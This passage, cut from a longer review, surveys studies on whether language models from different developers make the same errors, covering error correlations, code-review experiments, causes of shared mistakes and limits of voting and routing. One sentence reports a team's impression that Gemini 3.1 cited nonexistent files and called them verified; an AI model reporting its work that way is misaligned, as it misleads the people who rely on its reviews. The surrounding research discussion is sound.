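| Kim and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Goel and colleagues | checked, small effect | no | no |
| Kohli | partly, through human disagreement | partly, through each judge's typical confusions | partly, through clear-cut items and RewardBench |
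| Tieman and Markou | no, only the models' accuracy | yes, question by question | no audit |
| Bradley | no | no | only the seven most unanimous errors |
| *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* | yes, estimated from the models' own answers | not in the difficulty test | not in the difficulty test |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | partly, through the size of the quantity | no options to choose from | yes, by audit |

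## Whether each developer's models have mistakes of their own

Models from different developers make many of the same errors, but each also makes some that the others don't. The second premise is that these differences are consistent enough for a user to learn which model to trust on which questions.

A difference between two models counts as a developer's blind spot only if it meets three conditions. It must recur on new questions, because any two models will differ somewhere on a single test by luck. It must run in one direction, such as always missing a certain kind of bug or always giving probabilities that are too high, because a user can't correct for errors that have no direction. It must also persist in the next version, because a weakness that disappears with a new release was specific to one model.

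### Errors within a family and across families

If each developer's models make mistakes of their own, two models from the same developer should fail on the same questions more often than two from different developers. Chen compared the two kinds of pair in a pool of 15 models from nine developers, once on a mix of four fairly easy tests and once on the harder MMLU-Pro. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison at Amazon in *SynthAVE*, using 21 models to judge whether a product description supports a stated fact, such as the colour of a laptop stand.

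| Test | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Of 100 misses, a same-family partner gets right | Of 100 misses, a different-family partner gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, four easier tests | 0.528 | 0.459 | 38 | 43 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.402 | 0.380 | 48 | 50 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product facts | 0.53 | 0.34 | 38 | 53 |

The last two columns show what the correlations would imply if each model were wrong on 20% of the questions. If two models have the same error rate e and their errors have correlation r, then when one is wrong, the other has a (1 − e)(1 − r) chance of being right.

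On Chen's easier tests, a second model from another developer would correctly answer five more of every 100 questions the first model missed than one from the same developer would. On MMLU-Pro, it would answer two more. These differences are small compared with the 38 to 50 questions that either second model would get right. In a separate test, Chen repeatedly sampled his best single model, and the errors in its answers correlated at 0.80, compared with 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy. By the same formula, asking the same model again would correct 16 of every 100 misses, and asking a different one would correct 46. Most of what distinguishes a model's errors therefore seems specific to that model, and only a little is shared with its developer's other models.

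The gap of 0.022 could easily be noise. Chen gives no margins of error for the gaps between families, and his pool has only three models each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and one from each of six other developers, so the same-family figures are averages over nine pairs. With 200 MMLU-Pro questions, the correlation for a single pair is uncertain by about 0.06, and averaging reduces this only partly because all nine pairs answered the same questions. The small gap is still consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that a shared company adds little for commercial models.

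Chen suggests that the gap is wider on the mixed tests because model families specialise, so their differences show up mainly between subjects. But MMLU-Pro also covers many subjects, and nine pairs are too few to tell whether this explanation is right.

These gaps help predict how often a second model will be right where the first is wrong, but not on which questions. The correlation would be the same whether Claude models all failed at chemistry or all failed the same random set of questions, so it can't show which kinds of question a developer's models tend to get wrong.

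The largest gap in the table comes from Scarinci and colleagues, who used one model from each of seven developers and gave each model three different prompts. Their same-family pairs are the same model with two different prompts, so the 0.53 measures how much a model repeats its own mistakes when the wording changes. This is good evidence that individual models have blind spots, but no evidence about whether different models from the same developer share them. The models were also fairly old, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

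In their data, a gap of this size corresponded to a difference of 1.9 percentage points in accuracy. A majority vote of three models from different developers was right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Both figures may be slightly off, because the answer key depends partly on the judges. A person checked a label only if the judges' majority disagreed with the program that had generated it, so 88.9% of the labels were accepted automatically. If most judges shared the program's mistake, the mistake was recorded as the correct answer. An expert who audited 400 of the accepted labels overturned 12, so this can't have happened very often.

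### What each developer's models are good at

The best evidence for a lasting difference between developers comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities. It applies principal-component analysis to the scores of many models on many benchmarks, to find weighted sums of those scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible.

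The first component accounts for about half of the variance, and its main weights are all positive and of similar size. A model that does well on one benchmark therefore tends to do well on the others. Epoch AI compared the remaining components with those the same method finds in random data. Only the second stood out, and Epoch AI calls it "borderline significant".

This second component has positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models, including Claude Opus 4 and two 2024 versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5. The component describes a model relative to its own general level, so a high score means that Claude does better at computer tasks than its general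 ability would suggest, not that it beats every rival at them.

The pattern ran in the same direction across several versions of both developers' models. Epoch AI found the component and recognised it as Claude in the same set of scores, so the pattern has not been confirmed on new questions. Epoch AI also filled in each missing score using the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, this step would make the family look more uniform than it is. The newest model named at either end of the component is GPT-5, so the analysis doesn't show whether the pattern holds for 2026 models.

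Such profiles are limited in size, because models that rank high in one category of benchmark tend to rank high in others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. However, Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises these correlations. Users choose among models released at about the same time, which may be more specialised than the medians suggest.

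A skill profile might help a user choose one developer's model for mathematics and another's for computer tasks, but it can't identify the mathematics questions that the better model will miss. Programs that try to choose a model for each question have had little success so far.

### Bugs that only one model finds

Code review shows more directly which defects each reviewer misses, because reviewers list the defects they find and researchers can compare the lists. The usual measure is recall, the share of real defects that a reviewer finds.

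In *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, Stone (2026) analysed two months of reviews from one software team. Two to four models independently reviewed each of 18 pieces of work, and a person then decided which findings were real. Of the 154 confirmed defects, 87 (56.5%) were found by only one model. In a typical pair of models, both found about 37% of the defects that at least one of them found. Each of the five developers had a model that found a defect no other model did.

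Chance slips could produce similar numbers even if the models didn't have different blind spots. Suppose the same model reviews a program twice and finds a random half of the defects each time. On average, it finds a quarter of them both times, half of them once and a quarter never. Of the defects found at least once, two thirds turned up in only one review and one third in both. Both figures are close to Stone's, although this example has only one model and no blind spots. Stone acknowledges that the team never had a model review the same code twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement is chance.

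The study also overstates the gain from a second developer. It reports that one developer's models found 33.6% of the defects on average and two developers' models found 57.1%. But the study counts a defect as missed even if the developer's models never reviewed the code containing it. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, found 47 of the 100 defects in the code it reviewed, but the study divides 47 by all 154 defects.

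Other limits are harder to quantify. The reviews come from one team and mostly from one product. A Claude model helped draft the answer keys and was also one of the reviewers. The count omits defects that every model missed, so the study can't detect a blind spot that all the models share.

The results also don't show that each developer's models find a consistent share of defects. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 found 61%, 47% and 64% of the defects in the code they reviewed. Every other model in the study except Google's Gemini 3.1 fell within that range. The three Claude versions reviewed different code, and the samples are small, so the differences between them may not be real either.

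*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) includes the comparison missing from Stone. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short texts in Korean (Python code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks) and planted five errors in each. Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models then reviewed every text three times under each of several conditions.

Two separate reviews by Claude overlapped by 52%, two by GPT-5.4 by 59% and two by Gemini 2.5 Flash by 55%. The overlap between Claude and GPT-5.4 was 46%, and between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 37%. Changing the model therefore changes what a review finds, but even with the same model, more than 40% of the combined findings from two reviews appear in only one of them. Some of the additional difference between models may come from unequal ability, because a reviewer that finds few errors can't overlap much with one that finds many. The records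 for Claude are also weaker than the others because they contain no raw output.

Song also counted how many planted errors two reviews found together. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150, while two reviews by Claude found 64. The mixed pair did only slightly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, finding 82 of 145 errors compared with 76, and that difference could be due to chance. Someone with access to GPT-5.4 might have done about as well by running it twice.

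The next table shows the percentage of each kind of error that the four models found.

| Kind of planted error | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 48 | 35 | 48 | 58 |
| Contradiction within the text | 37 | 33 | 38 | 53 |
| Failure to allow for the context | 13 | 9 | 9 | 26 |
| No way to recover from a failure | 19 | 7 | 16 | 34 |
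| Missing function | 19 | 17 | 14 | 21 |

GPT-5.4 found the most errors of every kind, and all four models did best on factual errors and contradictions. If each developer's model had its own blind spots, different models should lead on different kinds of error, so the gaps between them look more like differences in general ability. The comparison is not quite even, because GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models also saw the original request for each text and Claude did not.

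The models show a more distinctive pattern when Song scores the three kinds of text separately, combining recall with the share of findings that are correct. On code, Claude scored 41%, higher than any of the other models. On tutorials, Claude scored between 17% and 25% in all four of its conditions, while the other models scored between 30% and 42% in all six of theirs. Claude may be weaker on tutorials in general, or it may have trouble only with its own writing, since it had written these tutorials and planted the errors. Claude also wrote many of its reviews in English, and the grading program looked for Korean keywords, which may have lowered its scores. Song tested only one version of Claude, so other versions may not show the same gap.

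### Reviewing each other's programs

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used newer models to test whether one developer's model can fix another's mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's without running them, and returned either the original or a corrected version. The self-reviews serve as a baseline for the cross-model reviews.

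| Writer | Reviewer | Failed programs fixed | Working programs broken | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (33 failures) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (33 failures) | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (10 failures) | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (10 failures) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude each fixed three of Claude's ten failures. GPT-5.5 should have fixed more than Claude did if it were strong where Claude is weak. It also broke 13 programs that had worked, so its review did more harm than good. Ten failures are too few to rule out a modest advantage for GPT-5.5, but there is no sign of one here.

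Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs led to 21 net fixes, compared with 15 when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own, so 15 of Claude's 21 are hard to credit to using a different developer's model. Claude was also the better programmer. GPT-5.5's programs succeeded 89.7% of the time after Claude's review, compared with 91.4% for Claude's own first drafts, and the pair cost about twice as much per task as Claude alone. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a review depends on how capable the reviewer is relative to the writer.

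### Caution, guessing and reputation

Models also differ in how readily they answer when uncertain. A model that reviews code and reports only high-confidence findings misses more bugs but raises fewer false alarms. Similarly, a model that declines to answer when its confidence is low avoids some wrong answers but loses some right ones.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) found a difference of this kind that passes two of the three tests. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported about a third more problems than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku found 29% of the real problems and Sonnet found 25%, but a smaller share of Haiku's reports were correct. On a separate benchmark with different code and a different judge, Haiku found 41% and Sonnet 22%, and Haiku was again less precise. The difference recurs on new questions and in the same direction, but both models come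 from Anthropic, so the difference can't be a trait of the developer.

The five models in the same study, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Minimax and Zhipu, all did poorly at finding performance bugs, such as code that queries a database once for every item in a list. Four found none of these bugs, and the fifth found 4.5%. Kumar and colleagues think the models couldn't have recognised them from the changed lines alone, without knowing how much data the program handles. If so, adding another developer's model would not help unless it also had that information.

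A developer's later models may be less cautious than its earlier ones, but the evidence is thin. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on code review over several rounds and found that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 were cautious and consistently missed many defects. In Stone's data, the later Qwen3.7-max and Kimi k2.6 found 51% and 47% of the defects, within the range of the three Claude Opus versions. The two studies used different code and answer keys, so this is not a proper before-and-after test.

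In the Amazon study, judges could answer "unknown" if a description didn't settle the matter, so the results cover both wrong guesses and wrongly declining to answer. The panel combined models from seven developers, and its majority vote still made 630 errors. In 275 of them it gave a definite verdict when the right answer was "unknown", and in 232 it answered "unknown" when the description did settle the matter. Scarinci and colleagues report these counts for the whole panel, not for each developer. They also counted any unreadable reply as "unknown", so some formatting failures look like caution.

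A reviewer from another developer can introduce mistakes of its own, at least when it judges products it knows little about. When GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models reviewed Claude's texts, 136 of their 1,995 false alarms were claims that a tool or feature mentioned in the text did not exist. Song suggests this happened because the models had learned from different training data, but identified these cases by keyword and did not check them by hand.

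A developer's forecasting models could have a mistake of their own, such as a steady lean towards yes or no, or probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model forecasters are often badly calibrated, so the events they call 80% likely happen noticeably more or less often than that. To attribute such an error to a developer, a researcher has to give the competing models the same questions and the same evidence, because a difference between forecasters in two papers could come from their search tools. Xu and colleagues avoid ranking models across papers, partly because an audit of 12 benchmark papers found that some did not describe the software around the model.

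Stone records several of the software team's impressions of how the models differed, but did not measure rates. Gemini 3.1 most often cited files that did not exist and called them verified. GPT models tended to exaggerate how serious a problem was when they had little evidence, and Claude was strong on the details of a single piece of code.

Gemini found only 6 of the 39 defects in the code it reviewed, which supports the team's poor opinion of it. But the people who prepared the answer keys knew which model had written each review, and the team stopped using Gemini before trying a later version. In Song's experiment, the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro found 25% to 29% of the planted errors, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 at 27%. The weakness is well supported for one version on one team's code, but that is not enough to expect it in Google's next model.

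## Why separately built models err alike

Two models from different developers share many of their errors, and two from the same developer share only slightly more, so most of the overlap must come from something developers have in common. The proposed causes are overlapping web text, training on other models' outputs, similar preference training, shared benchmarks and data suppliers, and internal representations that become alike as models improve.

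Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model on examples of requests and good replies. In preference training, they train it to produce replies that people, or programs standing in for people, rate highly. To show that one stage causes shared errors, a researcher has to change that stage, keep the others fixed and count the errors that the resulting models share. Comparing finished models shows only a correlation, because models built alike in one respect are usually built alike in others.

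### Overlapping web text

Developers train their models on much of the same public web. If thousands of pages repeat a false claim and only a few correct it, models trained to predict that text will tend to repeat the claim, whichever developer built them.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) gives correlational evidence. It compares the features that four language models assign to writing systems, such as phonetic encoding or left-to-right direction, with the features its data support. The models' departures from those data were nearly the same, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. The paper attributes this similarity to the text that all such models learn from, but it didn't test that explanation by varying the text. A flaw in the reference data would also look like an error that all four models share.

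The closest thing to an experiment uses much smaller models. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (Krishna, Garg and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of ELECTRA, a model with 14 million parameters that sorts text into categories. One version was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, and the other only on the text of the task's own training examples. Both then trained on the same labelled examples. On MNLI, the source of Kohli's sentence task, exactly one of the two was right on 14.8% of the items. For two models that started from the same pretrained version, the figure was 6.4% or 6.9%, depending on the version. The pair with different pretraining text also had the higher figure on the other seven datasets.

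These figures, combined with the models' accuracies, imply that the error correlation on MNLI was about 0.54 for models pretrained on different text and 0.8 for models built from the same pretrained version. More than half of the correlation therefore remained when the pretraining text was very different. Both models had learned from the same labels and faced the same hard items, and either could explain the remaining correlation.

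The difference in text may not explain the whole drop from 0.8 to 0.54. The pairs with the same text also shared a single pretraining run, so some of the drop may come from pretraining the models separately. The extra variety also didn't help accuracy much. On MNLI, combining two models pretrained on different text gave 82.3% accuracy, while combining two models both pretrained on Wikipedia and books gave 82.4%.

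None of the studies discussed here trains large language models that differ only in their pretraining text and then compares their factual errors. *From Architecture to Output* (2026), a study of why models make things up, leaves varying the pretraining data to future work. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, considered pretraining one model on several collections of text and rejected the idea as too costly.

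They ran a cheaper experiment instead. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each separately on two sets of instruction data, with three runs per combination. They then tested every model for 32 cognitive biases. In the test for anchoring, for example, a model must choose what share of a budget to allocate, and one version of the question first mentions 74%.

Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale where 0 means no grouping and 1 means tight, separate groups, sorting the models by base scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. The grouping by base is weak but statistically significant. Two biases ran in opposite directions in the original models, and most of the new models kept the direction of their base. The base models differ in architecture and size as well as training text, so the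 experiment can't identify which of these matters. It also measured biases rather than how many questions two models both get wrong.

### Training on other models' outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student learns the teacher's wrong answers along with the right ones, even where its own pretraining text would have led it to the right answer. Two companies that distil from the same teacher could therefore sell models that make the same mistakes. This can also happen by accident when a developer's training data includes web pages that language models wrote.

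Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 make nearly identical errors. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would a common base model.

Itzhak and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. These versions still grouped by base model, so training on the same ChatGPT answers did not override the differences between the base models.

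The other is by Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor that Claude wrote for each of five topics. When the added metaphor used the comparison that the model already made most often for that topic, that comparison's share of the model's answers rose to between 48% and 92%. When it used a food comparison that the model had never made, such as time as a sandwich, the model still did not use it.

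Fortier and colleagues conclude that this kind of training amplifies habits but can't introduce them. Their follow-up weakens that claim, because the model learned an implausible comparison for time after training on five to seven copies. Distillation usually repeats a teacher's habits far more often than that, so it could plausibly give a student errors that its base model lacked.

### Preference training and the "Artificial Hivemind"

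If developers reward similar replies in preference training, their models may all settle on the same narrow range of answers. The best-known evidence of such narrowing is in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as for a motto or a product description. For the main analysis, they gave each of 25 models 100 of these requests, 50 times each.

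They compared replies using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, and equals 1 when they point the same way. For 79% of model-request combinations, replies from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Replies to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

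Some of the overlap was word for word, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a line of phone cases. Most of the models' metaphors for time compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may add little variety if their training overlaps, but they don't test what causes the overlap.

These results don't show that the models share factual errors. The requests have no single right answer, so two models that write the same motto haven't made a shared mistake. The measure also depends mainly on subject and wording. If one reply dates a treaty to 1648 and another to 1684, they will score as nearly identical, although at most one is right. Replies that repeat the same falsehood in very different words can score as dissimilar.

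Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested how much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. They reanalysed replies from 43 of the original models and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. In the same replies, 90% of the metaphors for time included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how varied human answers to these requests would be.

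Tieman and Markou used the same 100 open-ended prompts to test directly whether models that reply alike also err alike. Their corrected score for shared wrong answers was 0.141 for the pairs whose replies were most similar in meaning and 0.139 for the least similar, so similarity in meaning did not predict which models would err together. A compression-based distance computed from the same replies was a modest predictor.

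Model families may become less alike in wording while their errors become more alike. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared releases from five model families between 2024 and 2026 on 25 features, including vocabulary, layout and opening phrases. The distance between families changed significantly on 21 features, and on 14 of those the families grew less alike. Goel and colleagues found, in a different set of models, that errors became more alike as accuracy rose.

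Fortier and colleagues provide better evidence on whether preference training causes the narrowing. They tested four open models after each stage of training. Replies from the same model were already very similar after instruction tuning, and the later stages raised the similarity only slightly. Base models also kept giving the same answers when prompted in certain ways. Preference training therefore seems to add to a narrowing that begins earlier. The study measured how much each model repeats itself, not whether different models make the same errors.

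Later training can also make models more distinct. Qiu and colleagues followed two models through training and found that each acquired its own conventions during instruction tuning. Preference training then strengthened or weakened some of these conventions.

### Shared benchmarks and data suppliers

Developers compare their models on many of the same public tests and keep the changes that raise the scores. If a test's answer key contains a mistake, a model that reproduces it scores higher. Developers also buy example answers and ratings from outside firms. A firm that sells to several developers could pass the same misconception on to all their models.

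*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) shows that shared data can have this effect in systems simpler than present-day chatbots. On standard fairness tests, when several decision-makers trained their systems on the same data, the same individuals were reliably more likely to get a bad result from all of them. When the decision-makers shared a large pretrained model instead, the results were mixed and depended on how they adapted it. The experiment measured unfavourable decisions, not factual errors.

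This cause could also explain the correlation that remained in the ELECTRA experiment, because both models had learned from the same labels, but item difficulty could explain it equally well.

### Similar internal representations

A model turns each text into long lists of numbers, called representations, before it produces an answer. Models that learn the same structure from language may develop similar representations even if they trained on different documents. If these models also wrongly group the same things together, they will make the same mistakes.

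Kim and colleagues suggest that models err alike because they learn similar internal representations. They cite work showing that researchers can translate one model's embeddings into another's and that different networks have similar internal activity at similar depths. This work and the finding that more accurate models err more alike make the explanation plausible, but the evidence is only correlational. To test the explanation, someone would have to make two models' representations less alike without changing their accuracy, then check whether they shared fewer errors.

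*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) finds that models with different designs, sizes and training text go through similar phases during training, judged by how closely their predictions follow simple statistics, such as how often short sequences of words occur. The study doesn't compare the models' mistakes, so it doesn't show that they make similar ones.

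Research on image recognition suggests that the convergence is incomplete. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that image models trained in different ways learn overlapping features, but each also learns some that the others lack. Combining two models' features helped more when their training had differed more, and different training data brought larger gains than different random starting points. The ELECTRA experiment showed no such benefit for text, so the result may not carry over to language models.

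### What undisclosed training data hide

Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how often a false claim appears in two models' training text, check whether the text included a benchmark's questions, or look for answers copied from another model. When two models make the same mistake, outsiders can't tell whether the cause was training on the same pages, training on outputs from the same third model, or the difficulty of the question.

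Disclosing training data would help, but it would not be enough to establish what causes an error. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that how often a comparison appeared in pretraining text did not by itself predict which metaphors a model would favour. Showing that a set of pages causes an error requires training the model again without them. Researchers can do this with small open models, but few outsiders could afford it for a leading one.

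### Choosing a model whose errors differ

Choosing a model from another vendor is the easiest change, but by itself it gives little protection against shared mistakes, because several companies can use the same web text, teacher models and data suppliers. A vendor may also have built its product on another company's base model. In Chen's tests, adding a partner model from a different developer helped only slightly more than adding one from the same developer.

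It therefore makes sense to ask which base model a product uses. The experiment that swapped instruction data supports choosing a different base model over a different fine-tuned version of the same one. But a different base model won't remove errors learned from falsehoods that are common across the web, and two base models may have learned from the same teacher model.

A specially trained model can help when general models lack knowledge of a field. Its training examples should come from an independent source, since answers generated by another model would pass on that model's errors. They should also repeat each important correction several times, because the metaphor experiment suggests that one example may not overcome an existing tendency. On questions outside that training, the model will probably make the same mistakes as its base model.

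The most direct remedy for falsehoods picked up from the web is to give each model a different reliable document to read before answering, so that it doesn't have to rely on what it remembers. Documents can also supply facts that no model could otherwise know, such as how much data a program handles, which the code reviewers in the previous section lacked. The documents should be written separately, because a mistake in a shared one can mislead every model.

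If greater capability makes models' errors more alike, none of these choices will help much among the strongest models. The user then needs a check that doesn't depend on a language model, such as running the program, redoing the calculation or asking a human expert.

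## Voting, routing and merging on questions with checkable answers

Exam questions, programming problems and puzzles have known answers, so they allow the most direct test of the third and fifth premises. Researchers put the same questions to every model, use a rule to turn the models' answers into one answer per question, and count how many are correct. They can then compare this score with the best single model's, and with the score from choosing a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one.

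### How each rule arrives at an answer

In a majority vote, every model answers the question separately. A program extracts the final answer from each reply, so that differently worded replies can count as the same vote, and returns the most common answer. Someone has to decide in advance how to break ties. In the Amazon study of product descriptions, Scarinci and colleagues let the most accurate of the tied judges decide.

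A weighted vote counts the votes of better models more heavily. If the models err independently and the two answers to a yes/no question are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a model with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)). This is because a yes from that model multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p), and multiplying such factors is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

Take the earlier example of one model with 90% accuracy and two with 60%. Their factors are 9, 1.5 and 1.5. The two weaker models have a combined factor of 2.25, so they can't overrule the strong one. The weighted vote therefore scores 90%, the same as the strong model alone, while the plain vote scored 79%. Two equally accurate models could overrule the strong one only if each had a factor above 3, which means an accuracy above 75%. Correlated errors make these weights wrong, because two models that repeat each other's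 mistakes should get less weight than two that don't. Scarinci and colleagues suggest giving less weight to redundant judges from the same family, but they did not try it.

A router predicts from the question alone which model to use. It learns this from earlier questions and a record of which models got each one right. The user pays for one answer plus the small cost of the prediction.

A cascade starts with a cheap model and checks its answer, for instance by repeating the question several times and measuring how often the answer stays the same. If the check gives a low score, the question goes to a stronger and more expensive model, whose answer replaces the first. Unlike a router, a cascade has an answer to use when deciding whether the question needs the stronger model.

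In merging, a model reads the question and all the replies, then writes a new answer. Merging can also happen in layers, with each model reading everything the previous layer wrote.

### The ceiling on choosing among answers

Let β be the co-failure rate. On that share of the questions every answer in the pool is wrong, so a rule that returns one of those answers can't score above 1 − β. A perfect router reaches this ceiling, because at least one model is right on every other question. If the best single model has accuracy a, the largest possible gain is

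(1 − β) − a = (1 − a) − β

Any gain from combining models has to come from questions that the best model gets wrong and some other model gets right. The share of such questions is the share that the best model misses minus the share that all the models miss.

The table applies this to two pools of three models, each answering four yes/no questions.

| | Questions missed by each model | Best single model | Ceiling | Majority vote |
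|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pool | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Second pool | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 50% | 100% | 25% |

In both pools, every model misses two questions and every pair shares exactly one miss, so each pair's error correlation is 0 and the formula for effective votes gives the full three. In the first pool, all three models miss question 1, but only one misses each of the others, so the vote reaches the ceiling. In the second, each question is answered correctly by at least one model, but on three of the four, two wrong models outvote the right one. Chen uses the same two patterns to prove that pairwise correlations can't determine the co-failure rate.

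The second pool has a higher ceiling than the first, but voting scores worse in it. For every question, at least one model in the second pool has the right answer, but that doesn't help a user who can't tell which model is right. Picking a model at random for each question would score 50% on average in either pool.

A larger pool may not raise the ceiling much. Suppose that a share h of the questions defeats every model, and that each model independently misses a share c of the rest. With m models, the co-failure rate is

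β = h + (1 − h)cᵐ

If h is 5% and c is 10%, a single model scores 85.5%. The ceiling is 94.05% for two models and 94.9% for three, and it stays below 95% however many models are added. Chen uses this formula to explain why pairwise correlations underestimate joint failure in large pools.

### How much room there is above the best model

Chen measured the ceiling on several tests. The easier mix contains school mathematics, science, general knowledge and competition mathematics. MATH-500 contains competition problems that require the model to write out its answers, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options. Chen identified the best single model in hindsight.

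| Test | Models | Questions | Best single model | Ceiling | Questions all models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier mix | 15 | 480 | 92.3% | 96.7% | 16 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15 | 200 | 85.0% | 97.0% | 6 |
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, with options | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 |

A perfect router would beat the best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, by 4.4 points on the easier mix (95% interval 2.7 to 6.2). On MMLU-Pro, where the best single model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gain would be 12 points (7.5 to 15.5).

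The co-failure rates are based on very few questions. The 5.2% rate on MATH-500 comes from 17 questions and has a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. In random subsets of the pool, its prediction was right for subsets of two models but increasingly too low for larger ones. The formula above would produce this pattern if there are some questions that every model gets wrong.

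A wrong answer key would also look like a joint failure. Chen kept only the 63 programming problems whose accepted solution passed his own grader, so a grader that rejected every correct program can't explain the five joint failures among them.

With 52 models in the pool, guessing alone could produce the 100% ceiling on GPQA-Diamond, so the ceiling is weak evidence that the models know the answers. If every model guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is 0.75⁵², or about one in three million.

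Chen tested this by removing the options from the same questions and asking 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 missed the same 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, a co-failure rate of 12.7% (6.2% to 22.0%). Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% and the best model's from 91% to 77%. Five language models graded the written answers against the official ones by majority vote. The co-failure rate would be 24.1% if all five had to accept an answer and 3.8% if one were enough, so the exact rate is uncertain but above zero even under the most lenient rule. The 51 questions without complete results were harder than the rest, so leaving them out probably lowered the measured rate.

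Multiple-choice tests therefore overstate how well always picking the best answer from several models could work on open questions, which are what most people ask these models.

These figures come from a single-author preprint of June 2026. The 67-model pool includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but excludes models built only to reason at length before answering. Those models might miss fewer of the mathematics problems, both individually and as a group.

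### Why routers captured so little of it

Chen tried four routers on the easier mix. The first learned from the words and subject of each question. On questions it had not trained on, it scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. That gain is 9% of the gap between the best single model and the ceiling, with an interval from −67% to 50%. The second, a more elaborate program that predicted whether each model would be right, scored slightly below the best single model. The third, trained to name the best model directly, fell below the best single model by more than the full gap to the ceiling. For the fourth, Chen showed GPT-5-mini each question with a summary of every model's strengths. It chose the best overall model every time, so it gained nothing.

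His explanation is that when the leading models disagree, the text of a question is little help in predicting which one will be right. Developers' skill profiles don't help much either.

A shortage of examples could also explain it. On the easier mix, the best model missed about 37 of the 480 questions, including 16 that every other model also missed. That left about 21 questions, across training and testing, on which a router could have improved on the best model. On MMLU-Pro, where there was more to gain, Chen reports only that routing did worse than the best single model. He did not train a router on the larger pool, whose questions he had not stored. His result is good evidence that a router built from a few hundred graded questions won't help much, but weaker evidence about one trained on a company's full records.

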